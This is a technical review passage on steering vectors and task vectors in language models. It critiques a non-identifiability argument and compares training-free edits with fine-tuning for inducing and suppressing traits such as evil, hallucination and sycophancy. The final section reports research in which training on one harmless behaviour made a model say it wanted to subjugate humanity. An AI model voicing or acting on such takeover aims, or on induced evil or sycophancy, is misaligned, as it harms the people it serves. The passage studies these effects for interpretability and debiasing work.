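Braun built vectors for each behaviour with seven prompt formats, which used different combinations of three elements: an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and the answer itself. Vectors for the same behaviour had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but their average effects were similar. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy to steer with the others.

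On individual questions, the effects of vectors from different formats were much less closely related than these averages suggest, and some were negatively correlated. Two vectors can raise sycophancy by the same average amount while changing the answers given to different users.

A more repeatable vector does not necessarily steer better. When the prompts contained an instruction but no answer, vectors from ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the 500-pair vector for most behaviours, but vectors from this format steered no better than the others. Every pair contains the same two instructions, so the activation differences may be similar across pairs mainly because they reflect the instructions' wording. The steering comparison may be somewhat unfair to these vectors, though, because Braun tested all seven kinds of vector on prompts in one format, which had no instruction.

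Geometry explains how such different vectors can have similar effects. Adding a small vector **v** to the activation changes any single score, such as the preference for "she" over "he", by about **g**·**v**, where **g** is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. Two vectors of equal length that each have a cosine of 0.3 with **g** therefore change the score equally, but the cosine between them can be anything from −0.82 to 1. At most 11 mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.3 with **g**, because their squared cosines with **g** cannot add up to more than 1.

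A bias vector is therefore never unique if it only has to produce a given change in one bias score. A stronger claim is that different vectors can produce exactly the same outputs.

### The argument for non-identifiability

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this stronger claim. A steering vector is identifiable if no other vector, apart from a rescaled copy, gives the same outputs for all prompts and strengths. They argue that steering vectors are not identifiable, in three steps:

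1. For small α, the model's output scores **o** change linearly: **o**(**h** + α**v**) ≈ **o**(**h**) + αJ**v**. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, contains the rate of change of every output score with respect to every component of the activation.
2. J has a null space, meaning that there are nonzero vectors **n** for which J**n** = 0.
3. Therefore J(**v** + **n**) = J**v**, so **v** and **v** + **n** give the same outputs. Since **n** can have any length, infinitely many vectors are equivalent to **v**.

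The third step follows from the other two. The first is reasonable for weak steering, but many useful interventions need stronger steering. Shih and colleagues needed function vectors dozens of times longer than the natural difference in activations, and a linear approximation may be badly wrong at that strength.

The second step is the weakest. In Llama 3.1 8B, J has about 128,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and 4,096 columns. A matrix with more rows than columns need not have a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that the rank could equal the number of columns, but argue that J has a low effective rank, with many directions that barely affect the output. However, a long enough step along such a direction will still produce a visible change. Their argument would then establish only a limited range of nearly equivalent vectors, which is less than they claim to prove.

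The Jacobian J also depends on the prompt. For **v** and **v** + **n** to be equivalent on all prompts, **n** must lie in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. The directions that have no effect for a prompt about a nurse may differ from those that have no effect for a prompt about a carpenter, and the two sets may have no direction in common.

To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath did not measure J. They recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions along which the activations varied, finding 57 to 63 in Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B. They treat the remaining directions as having no effect. But a covariance matrix from 200 activations can have a rank of at most 199, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look inactive whatever the model did. Nor does a lack of variation mean that later layers would ignore a push in that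 direction. (The published null-space fractions, 94% for Llama and 86–88% for Qwen, also contain a slip. They match a division by 1,000 instead of by the number of dimensions, and the correct figures are 98–99% and 93–94%.)

### Testing for equivalent vectors

In their main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed difference-of-means vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. They added a random perpendicular vector to each and compared the resulting replies with those from the original vector. They report Cohen's d, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. With 100 test prompts, chance would give about 0.11 if the scores were independent, so the experiment found hardly any difference.

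However, the added vector may have been too short to change the steering vector's direction much. It had length 1, while the steering vector kept its natural length L. The cosine between the original and the altered vector is L/√(L² + 1), which is 0.71 if L is 1, 0.98 if L is 5 and 0.995 if L is 10. Without knowing L, we can't tell whether the experiment compared two different directions or two nearly identical ones.

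A second experiment added perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector and measured how far the output scores for the next token moved. The scores moved 54% to 105% as far as they had with the steering vector, so the perpendicular vectors were not in the null space, where adding them would have changed nothing.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this shift was smaller than the distance between the outputs under **v** and under a random vector of the same length. But that comparison makes two changes, removing **v** and adding the random vector, while the perpendicular test makes only one. If the two changes are unrelated, their combined size should be the square root of the sum of their squares. The last column of the table gives this prediction, assuming that a random vector moves the scores as much as the perpendicular one.

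| Model and trait | Shift from **v** | Further shift from perpendicular vector | Distance between **v** and random vector | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 | 163.6 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 | 135.4 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 226.7 | 239.1 |

The prediction is within about 7% of the measured distance in nine of the ten model-trait combinations. The perpendicular vectors therefore behaved like random vectors, and the experiment provides no evidence of a null space.

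For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared two steering vectors, the difference of means and the first principal component of the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet the replies they produced differed by a Cohen's d of only 0.19. Across all ten pairs of vectors, the cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and no d exceeded about 0.25.

Two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 can have equal effects, but only if neither has a cosine above 0.48 with the gradient. Two vectors that do almost nothing would also produce similar replies, and the comparison does not include the unsteered model. Weak effects are the more likely explanation because a principal component's sign is arbitrary. If the components steered strongly, about half of them should have pushed the trait the wrong way and produced large differences from the first vector. The chance that all ten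 pointed the right way is about one in a thousand. The researchers could have chosen the signs to match the effects, but they do not mention doing so. Steering with each component's sign reversed would show which explanation is correct.

Another experiment used prompts from different topics and genres. For truthfulness and agreeableness, the difference between the original and altered vectors reached a d of about 0.7 even on prompts like those used to build the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier trait scores. But noisier scores have a larger standard deviation, which would make d smaller for the same difference.

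Nguyen and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence that different vectors can have the same effect. They built two kinds of vector by averaging, one from labelled replies and one from template replies, and trained two more by gradient descent on the vector itself. On MMLU questions, all four kinds raised the rate at which Gemma 3 12B mentioned the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the trained vectors were almost exactly perpendicular to the averaged ones. But the effect on GPQA was only about six points and could have been zero, and they did not publish cosines for the MMLU vectors, which had the large effect.

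So the formal argument does not prove that several vectors give identical outputs, and the experiments do not show this either. Still, as Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude, many different vectors can change a bias score equally, so a successful steering test does not show that the vector is the model's own representation of the bias. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also distinguishes something that can be used to control behaviour from a variable that the model uses in its own computation. To show that the model uses a variable, the paper recommends testing whether the effect transfers to other data, whether it is specific to a small subspace, and whether the intervention combines properly with the rest of the computation.

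Additional assumptions can also narrow the choice of vector, and *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) notes that reaching a smaller set of equivalent answers generally requires stronger assumptions. For example, one could choose the shortest vector that produces a given change in a bias score. For a small change in the score on a single prompt, that vector is unique and points along the score's gradient, though it may not be the direction in which biased and neutral text differ.

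### The same questions for task vectors

Training with a different random seed changes the order of the examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of the update. The resulting task vectors will differ, but we don't yet know by how much. Computing the 45 pairwise cosines between the ten Bias Vectors that Shirafuji and colleagues trained would give a first estimate and take little compute. For LoRA, the comparison should use the product BA, because many pairs of B and A give the same product.

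Weights also have exact symmetries. In a multilayer perceptron, swapping two hidden units together with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes, for positive x,

f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁x) + a₂ max(0, w₂x)

Suppose the original network has w = (1, 2) and a = (1, −1), so f(x) = −x. Fine-tuning changes w₁ to 1.1, which gives −0.9x. Subtracting the task vector from the original weights gives −1.1x, an equal change in the opposite direction. Swapping the units in the fine-tuned network gives w = (2, 1.1) and a = (−1, 1). This network still computes −0.9x, but subtracting its task vector from the original weights gives w = (0, 2.9) and a = (3, −3), which computes −8.7x.

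Adding either task vector to the original model reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, but only the first is useful for removing what the fine-tuned model learned. Short fine-tuning runs from the same original model are unlikely to swap units, so this symmetry matters mainly when comparing separately pretrained models.

Venkatesh and Kurapath describe a related symmetry for steering vectors. If an invertible matrix A transforms a layer's activations and the next layer's weights are adjusted to compensate, the vector A**v** has the same effect in the new network as **v** had in the old one. A transformer's residual connections and normalisation rule out most such transformations, and those that remain do not make a vector ambiguous within one fixed model.

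Task vectors have a much clearer null space than steering vectors. If a layer's inputs on all the prompts of interest span only some directions, a change to the weight matrix that acts only on the other directions has no effect on those prompts. Many task vectors can therefore produce the same biased behavior on a benchmark, and the resulting models may behave differently on new text. Uniqueness is not a reason to prefer fine-tuning, although fine-tuning might still be more repeatable.

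### Transfer across datasets and cues

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well vectors transfer. They used four kinds of cue on GPQA, and the Stanford cue on GPQA, MMLU and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Only Gemma 3 12B, the largest of their three models, responded reliably. Vectors built from the same kind of data as the test raised its rate of mentioning the Stanford cue by 26 points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA.

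Vectors from other datasets or cues worked about as well as the test setting's own. Across all three models, the effect of a transferred vector correlated closely with the effect of the test setting's own vector (0.87 for cues and 0.97 for datasets), but only weakly with the effect in the setting it came from (0.11 and 0.22). The high correlations are partly an artefact of using the same test questions for both measurements. They fell to 0.41 and 0.75 when Nguyen and colleagues used separate halves of the questions, partly because the smaller samples are noisier.

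This pattern could mean that all the vectors share a direction for mentioning cues. It could also mean that some settings respond to almost any disturbance, and the experiments include no random vector to rule this out. Tripling the steering strength hardly changed the effects, which is unexpected for a direction that controls the behaviour. On MMLU, the steered rate was already 89% and had little room to grow, but this does not explain the results on BBH or GPQA.

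The steering worked as intended. On MMLU, it cut the share of cue-following answers that didn't mention the cue from 31% to 5%, while the model chose the suggested answer about as often as before. The vector made the cue's influence more visible without reducing it, which is a limitation if the aim is to remove a bias.

The cosine similarity between vectors predicted poorly whether they would transfer between datasets. In Gemma 3 12B, the GPQA and MMLU vectors had a cosine of 0.78. The BBH vector had a cosine of 0.04 with the MMLU vector but still worked on MMLU. This pair is weak evidence that a behaviour has several directions, because the BBH vector came from layer 3 and the MMLU vector from layer 10, and the layers in between can turn one direction into another. In Qwen3.5 9B, the vectors from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering had little effect.

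The choice of layer and examples also affects how similar the vectors look. In Gemma 3 4B, the vectors for different cues showed no consistent similarity when the layer was chosen separately for each cue, but vectors built from template replies at one shared layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.88. Some of this similarity probably comes from the shared templates, just as shared speakers made the emotion directions look more alike.

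### Separating the parts of a mixed vector

A vector may transfer poorly because it averages several different things. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) try to separate them. They pair each activation from the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts and take the difference. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few reusable vectors. It has 16 of these vectors and uses about four at a time. Their weights cannot be negative, so each vector can only contribute in one direction.

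Hiramatsu and colleagues interpret each vector by steering the model with it and having another model describe how the replies change. They keep the distinct, relevant vectors whose descriptions match their effects. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between medical and general text separated into parts such as cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases. The difference between unsafe and safe replies contained parts for hacking and propaganda, but also one for stating that a request is illegal.

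Consistency was measured by asking a model to name the main concept that steering added to each of 128 replies, then averaging the similarity between the names.

| Texts | Model and layer | Difference of means | Average of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 |
| Medical | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 |
| Unsafe | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 |
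| Unsafe | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 |

The parts were more consistent than the difference of means in seven of the eight combinations tested. In the exception, the difference of means represented little besides cyberattacks. A single average can therefore be very consistent because it captures one narrow part of a broad category.

Some of the improvement comes from discarding unclear vectors. When Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same selection to randomly chosen individual differences, those also improved, though usually by less. The decomposition is also not unique, because the researchers choose how many vectors the autoencoder has, and several negative activations can be matched more than once or not at all.

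For social bias, researchers could use the method to test whether a vector built from stereotyped sentences contains separate parts for gender, occupation and hostile wording. They could then steer with the gender part alone and measure whether religion and age scores still change. Dubey's contrast set of prejudiced statements would suit this, but its 70 pairs are probably too few, given that Hiramatsu and colleagues trained on the tokens of thousands of replies.

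## Direct comparisons of training-free and fine-tuned directions

A comparison of training-free and fine-tuned directions is fairest when both are estimated from the same examples, in the same model, and scored on the same questions. Perin and colleagues did this for three traits (evil, hallucination and sycophancy) in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

### The Training-Free Task Vectors benchmark

For each trait, the model answered 20 questions under five system prompts that called for the trait and five that discouraged it, ten times each. After a judge model had filtered the replies, at most 1,000 of each kind remained. Perin and colleagues used them in five methods:

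- steering, which adds the difference of means at one layer
- Steer2Edit, which edits individual attention heads and neurons
- Training-Free Task Vectors, or TFTV, which add a rank-one edit along the difference of means to the attention weights of 6 to 17 layers
- task vectors, from a rank-32 LoRA fine-tune on the replies that show the trait
- contrastive weight steering, or CWS, which computes a weight change from two fine-tunes, one on replies that show the trait and one on replies that don't

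To induce a trait, they applied each method with a positive sign and asked 20 test questions without instructing the model to show the trait. To suppress the trait, they reversed the sign and added system prompts instructing the model to show it. GPT-4.1 mini scored the replies from 0 to 100. The table gives the trait scores for Llama.

| Trait and test | Unedited | Steering | Steer2Edit | TFTV | Task vector | CWS |
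|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, induced | 0.00 | 14.06 | 26.69 | 63.26 | 95.62 | 90.67 |
| Evil, suppressed | 95.42 | 58.67 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 8.59 | 1.64 |
| Hallucination, induced | 17.03 | 61.51 | 89.25 | 98.55 | 94.54 | 99.09 |
| Hallucination, suppressed | 97.53 | 79.13 | 5.31 | 1.85 | 26.02 | 3.26 |
| Sycophancy, induced | 3.60 | 63.86 | 81.44 | 94.64 | 89.55 | 87.13 |
| Sycophancy, suppressed | 92.06 | 53.65 | 5.31 | 14.62 | 32.29 | 24.91 |

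In both models, TFTV did better than the task vector in every comparison except inducing evil. The task vector induced evil much better in Llama and somewhat better in Qwen (74 compared with 62). Plain steering was weak in Llama but not always in Qwen, where it induced sycophancy as well as TFTV (both about 90) and left less evil than the task vector did (13 compared with 24).

Perin and colleagues measured ability with MMLU and GSM8K. In Llama, TFTV kept MMLU within about 0.2 points of the original 68.3 and lowered GSM8K by at most 3.7 points. The task vector that induced evil lowered GSM8K from 77.1 to 60.0. For hallucination in Qwen, task vectors preserved GSM8K better than TFTV. The original score was 78.5. Inducing the trait changed it to 74.2 with TFTV and 79.5 with the task vector, and suppressing the trait lowered it to 72.6 with TFTV and 76.7 with the task vector.

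TFTV harmed the model's writing more than its exam scores. When it induced hallucination in Llama, coherence fell from 90.5 to 73.9, whereas the task vector lowered it only to 89.4. When TFTV induced evil, coherence was 70.6 in Llama and 70.9 in Qwen, just above the required minimum of 70. Its evil scores therefore depend partly on the choice of that minimum.

Perin and colleagues note that intermediate averages often combine prompts that reliably bring out the trait with prompts that hardly bring it out, so an evil score of 63 does not mean that every reply was moderately evil.

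### Removing several traits at once

One attraction of task vectors is that they can be added together, so Perin and colleagues also subtracted all three traits at once. These are the results for Llama:

| Method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 95.42 | 97.53 | 92.06 | 68.26 | 77.10 |
| Steering | 17.05 | 56.22 | 28.34 | 67.04 | 55.04 |
| Steer2Edit | 0.51 | 12.46 | 2.11 | 39.32 | 32.30 |
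| TFTV | 0.03 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 68.36 | 79.15 |
| Task vectors | 0.25 | 44.71 | 6.16 | 59.62 | 32.90 |
| CWS | 0.00 | 5.55 | 5.50 | 61.39 | 1.52 |

TFTV is the only method here that nearly eliminated all three traits and kept the model's abilities. But its replies to the sycophancy prompts became less coherent, scoring 61, compared with 90 when Perin and colleagues subtracted sycophancy alone. The task vectors interfered with one another. When combined, they left more hallucination (45) than the hallucination vector did by itself (26).

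In Qwen, the combined task vectors preserved ability better than TFTV, scoring 74.0 on GSM8K compared with 69.6. But their hallucination score was still 32, compared with less than 1 for TFTV, and coherence on the evil prompts fell to 43.

### What the design favours

Perin and colleagues chose each method's settings to induce a trait as strongly as possible, then reversed the sign for the suppression tests. The best strength for adding a trait need not be the best for removing it. This choice hurt CWS's results most. In Llama, the reversed hallucination edit lowered GSM8K accuracy from 77.1% to 0.3%, a collapse like BERT's at large λ. A smaller edit might have suppressed the trait with less damage.

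Task vectors had a different disadvantage. Perin and colleagues list the settings they chose for every other method but no scale for task vectors, which suggests that they used λ = 1 throughout. Ilharco and colleagues, by contrast, tried several values of λ on held-out data. A larger λ might have removed more hallucination and sycophancy, so the benchmark probably understates how well task vectors can suppress a trait.

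The search for settings used only the trait score and coherence, not MMLU or GSM8K. This may have hurt Steer2Edit, which lost four to six points on MMLU in the single-trait tests on Llama. When Sun and colleagues compared methods at equal performance on other tasks, Steer2Edit beat the best steering method by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness.

The suppression tests probably favour the training-free methods because the tests use system prompts similar to those used to compute the difference of means. If the vector partly represents following such instructions, subtracting it would reduce any bad behaviour that a system prompt requests. TFTV's effects on other traits fit this explanation. In Qwen, subtracting only the hallucination vector lowered the evil score from 70 to 0.02, slightly below the 0.17 that remained after subtracting the evil vector, and lowered the sycophancy score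 from 65 to 7. In Llama, subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the evil score from 95 to 26.

However, the hallucination edits were also larger. In Llama, they covered 17 layers, compared with six for evil. The benchmark does not include a random edit of the same size, which would show how much of the effect comes from general disturbance. The resemblance between prompts can't explain all of TFTV's success, because steering used the same kind of vector and suppressed hallucination much less in Llama.

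The fine-tuning runs were small. Each task vector came from at most 1,000 replies that the model itself wrote to 20 questions, and CWS training ran for at most 100 steps. Using the same replies for every method is a fair test of how much each can extract from them. But fine-tuning can also use text the model didn't write, and a larger, more varied set might have produced better task vectors. Some of the lost ability may also come from updating the input and output embeddings in full during training, which adds about a billion weights to Llama's task vector.

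### Tests without a request for the trait

Perin and colleagues also applied TFTV to existing datasets without instructions to show a trait. They used the evil edit for Moral Stories, which tests moral judgment, and the hallucination edit for TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. The sycophancy edit was for questions where the user has an opinion on language technology (NLP), philosophy or politics. Higher scores are better on the first three rows and worse on the sycophancy rows.

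| Test | Llama: added | Original | Subtracted | Qwen: added | Original | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories | 45.7 | 50.1 | 55.5 | 44.8 | 48.7 | 53.3 |
| TruthfulQA, best answer | 35.0 | 37.6 | 39.2 | 28.3 | 48.0 | 52.8 |
| TruthfulQA, probability of true answers | 52.0 | 54.5 | 56.3 | 42.9 | 64.7 | 69.0 |
| Sycophancy, NLP | 97.9 | 95.3 | 92.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 88.0 |
| Sycophancy, philosophy | 94.4 | 91.2 | 88.2 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
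| Sycophancy, politics | 82.7 | 83.5 | 75.3 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 80.3 |

The edits moved 21 of the 24 scores in the expected direction, and all three exceptions concern politics. This is good evidence that the edits capture more than the wording of the system prompts. But subtraction had a modest effect, lowering Llama's sycophancy by three to eight points on these questions, whereas the same edit had lowered instructed sycophancy from 92 to 15. These numbers are not directly comparable because the two scales differ. Still, Llama remained highly sycophantic on all three subjects.

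Perin and colleagues did not test task vectors on these datasets, so their comparison with fine-tuning covers only the suppression of instructed traits. They also used TFTV to induce the three traits in Gemma 4 E2B and Ministral 3 14B, where the evil score reached 84 and 69 respectively. They did not compare these results with fine-tuning either.

### Trained and untrained steering vectors

The benchmark does not include a trained steering vector, so plain steering could have done badly in Llama either because a constant shift is too simple or because the difference of means is a poor estimate of the best shift. Xu and colleagues provide the missing comparison. They changed one layer of Gemma-2-9B in four ways and tested it on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts. The table shows results after ordinary supervised training.

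| Method | Psychopathy (accuracy) | Power-seeking (0–4) | Other concepts (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 1.87 | 0.48 |
| Difference of means | 53% | 2.95 | 1.16 |
| Trained steering vector | 97% | 3.30 | 1.70 |
| LoRA | 100% | 3.41 | 1.76 |
| Fine-tuned weights of one layer | 100% | 3.50 | 1.66 |

The trained vector did nearly as well as LoRA, so a constant shift is enough for most of these tasks. The difference of means did much worse, especially on psychopathy, where it reached 55% in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 97% for a trained vector. Part of the gap may come from steering strength, since training sets the vector's length as well as its direction.

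*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar gap across 18 models and nine behaviours. Trained vectors, one for each layer, averaged 0.68, while untrained vectors averaged 0.17, even though the researchers picked the best of six versions for each test. The untrained vectors came close only for writing in bullet points (0.88 compared with 0.89). For speaking French, talking like a pirate and playing a grumpy critic, they did no better than the original model, while the trained vectors scored 0.19 to 0.43.

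TFTV also starts from a difference of means, but it matched or beat fine-tuning on two of the three traits Perin and colleagues studied. A training-free direction may therefore be adequate even when adding it at a constant strength does not work well enough.

### Contextual steering compared with LoRA and ReFT

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the direction from a probe and train only its strength. At each layer, they replace the activation **h** with

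**h** + (**c**·**h** + c₀)**d**

The direction **d** is the one in which a nonlinear probe's output changes most on average. The vector **c** and the number c₀ set the steering strength for each activation. Gradient descent trains both while the model's weights stay fixed. The input-dependent part has the same form as TFTV's rank-one edit, except that training determines how it depends on the input.

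They compared this contextual steering with fixed-strength steering, LoRA and ReFT, which trains low-rank changes to activations instead of weights. The 11 tasks include rewriting bad film reviews as good ones, writing code in C++ without being asked and refusing toxic requests. None of them tests social bias. For each task, they trained the probe on 50 to 200 labelled prompts, and trained contextual steering, LoRA and ReFT on the same ten prompts with completions. Both adapters had rank one, so each learned a single output direction per layer. The table shows average accuracy on ten of the tasks, with 50 test prompts each.

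| Model | Probe direction, fixed strength | Probe direction, contextual strength | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 86.3% | 78.8% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.1% | 88.4% | 77.9% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.6% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 58.3% | 62.4% | 65.1% |

Contextual steering did best in the three larger models. The choice of direction mattered less than how the researchers applied it. At a fixed strength, logistic regression, the difference of means and the nonlinear probe gave similar results. A fixed strength was about as good as a contextual one for film reviews and elaborate vocabulary, but much worse for step-by-step reasoning and translation.

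The table leaves out answering harmful requests, a task on which LoRA and ReFT never scored above 2%. The probe direction scored 39–76% with a fixed strength and 65–88% with a contextual strength. Fine-tuning may have failed because the training examples for this task contained only the opening of a harmful reply. In the TFTV benchmark, with up to 1,000 full replies, fine-tuning was the best way to induce evil.

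Ten completions are also very few for fine-tuning. With 100, LoRA averaged 76–90% over all 11 tasks, depending on the model, and contextual steering averaged 69–91%. LoRA did better in the two smaller Llama models and slightly worse in the other two. With ten completions, raising LoRA's rank to four or eight did not consistently help. The probe direction's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer written examples, although it needs extra labelled prompts.

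### Nearly perpendicular directions with similar effects

Hsu and colleagues also compared the directions themselves. The Alpaca task is to follow an instruction without the formatting that normally marks it as a user's message. For this task, the average absolute cosines across layers were:

| Pair of directions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and LoRA | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
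| Probe and ReFT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA and ReFT | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Expected for random directions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The probe and LoRA directions are almost as close to perpendicular as two random directions, yet both improved the behaviour. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy on this task rose from 72% to 97% with contextual steering and to 96% with LoRA. Hsu and colleagues report that the methods also produced similar behaviour on most other tasks, where the average cosine between the probe and LoRA directions never exceeded 0.05. By contrast, Herbster and colleagues found cosines of 0.80 to 0.99 between two training-free estimates made from the same recordings.

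LoRA and ReFT trained on the same completions with the same objective, but their directions were also nearly perpendicular to each other on the Alpaca task. Their highest average cosine on any task was 0.19. With rank-one adapters and ten examples, there was no single fine-tuned direction for the probe to match, so the difference between the probe's direction and the fine-tuned ones doesn't show that the probe's was wrong. Methods can produce similar behaviour with different directions because many vectors can change a score equally.

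The comparison also covers only part of what fine-tuning changes. LoRA edited every layer, and changes in earlier layers affect later ones. The total shift in the residual stream at a given layer may therefore point in a different direction from the one LoRA learned there. A better comparison would use the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompts, as Cao and colleagues did for insecure code. Taking the difference cancels whatever the prompts contribute equally to both models.

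### Fine-tuned directions as detectors

To test the directions as detectors, Hsu and colleagues took the activation at the last token of each prompt, measured its component along a direction and used that one number to predict the prompt's label. The table shows accuracy averaged over all layers and all 11 tasks.

| Model | Probe | LoRA | ReFT | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.1% | 70.6% | 68.9% | 66.4% |
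| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.1% | 71.9% | 68.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.0% | 69.8% | 68.2% | 65.8% |

The fine-tuned directions were only two to six points better than random ones, which averaged 87–95% at their best layers. Random directions beat the 50% expected from guessing because the labels are easy to predict. In most tasks, the two classes differ by a fixed instruction, such as whether to use simple or complex vocabulary, and this changes the activation in many directions at once.

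The labels for toxic requests depend on what the user wrote, so this task is closer to detecting bias in ordinary text. The probe directions averaged 80–86% on this task, and the LoRA directions averaged 55–60%.

The test favours the probe because the probe was trained on labels of this kind, while the adapters were trained on only ten completions and no labels. Hsu and colleagues also tested only the output direction **b** of LoRA's rank-one update **ba**ᵀ, and there is no particular reason to expect **b** to be a good detector. Testing **a**, which determines how strongly each input triggers the update, would show whether fine-tuning had learned to recognise the concept.

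### Detecting a bias, changing it and matching training

These results require a distinction between three things that a bias vector might do.

| Aim | What the direction must do | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the bias | Separate biased text from unbiased text | Accuracy on new text without the usual confounds |
| Change the bias | Make biased output more or less likely | Steering, compared with other vectors of equal length |
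| Match training | Change the model's behaviour as fine-tuning would, including side effects | Comparison of steered and fine-tuned models on many kinds of prompt |

Monitoring a model requires only a direction that detects the bias, and debiasing requires one that changes it. The direction needs to match the one produced by fine-tuning only when it is used in place of a fine-tuned model, for example to predict the other effects of the training.

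Whether one direction can both detect and change a behaviour depends on the behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the direction that controlled the format of a model's output also detected that format almost perfectly. For hallucination, a dedicated detector separated fake from real cases perfectly (AUC 1.000), but the direction that changed the behaviour had an AUC of only about 0.7 as a detector. The cosine between the detecting and changing directions was close to chance for both behaviours, so it could not have revealed this difference.

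Hsu and colleagues show even more clearly that a direction can change a behaviour without representing it. Random directions averaged 47–72% over the 11 tasks, depending on the model, when the steering strength was trained to vary with context, compared with 23–36% at a fixed strength. With trained strength, random directions were competitive with the probe directions on six tasks. Training had set when and how strongly to steer, and later layers could turn even an arbitrary change in activations into the right behaviour. Successful steering with a trained strength is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents the behaviour.

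Matching the effects of fine-tuning is the hardest aim, even with a vector taken from a fine-tuned model. For example, Cao and colleagues' vectors reproduced the harmfulness too strongly and the coding habit too weakly.

### When one behaviour brings out another

A training-free vector can still reproduce some side effects of fine-tuning. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied cases where fine-tuning a model on one behaviour brings out another. They created such couplings by training Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictional characters. One character was interested in quantum mechanics and wanted to conquer humanity. After training on the documents, the model showed neither behaviour. But fine-tuning it to express an interest in quantum mechanics also made it say that it wanted to subjugate humanity. The same fine-tuning had no such effect on a model that had not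 been trained on the documents.

They then replaced the second round of training with a difference-of-means vector for the harmless behaviour. Adding this vector also brought out the other behaviour, in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of replies for the three characters. These are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, and each appears to be based on only ten replies. The same procedure did not bring out the coupled behaviours in a model that had not been trained on the documents.

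Overlap between the two directions could explain this result, so Hahm and colleagues removed the steering vector's component along the direction of the coupled behaviour. That behaviour still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of replies. So the coupling must come at least partly from how the model responds to the vector. The same could be true of side effects between social biases.

Hahm and colleagues prevented the side effect by training the model, before the second round of fine-tuning, to be less likely to give replies showing the coupled behaviour. The behaviour then never appeared for any of the three characters. But this method required more training and only worked because they already knew which behaviour to remove.
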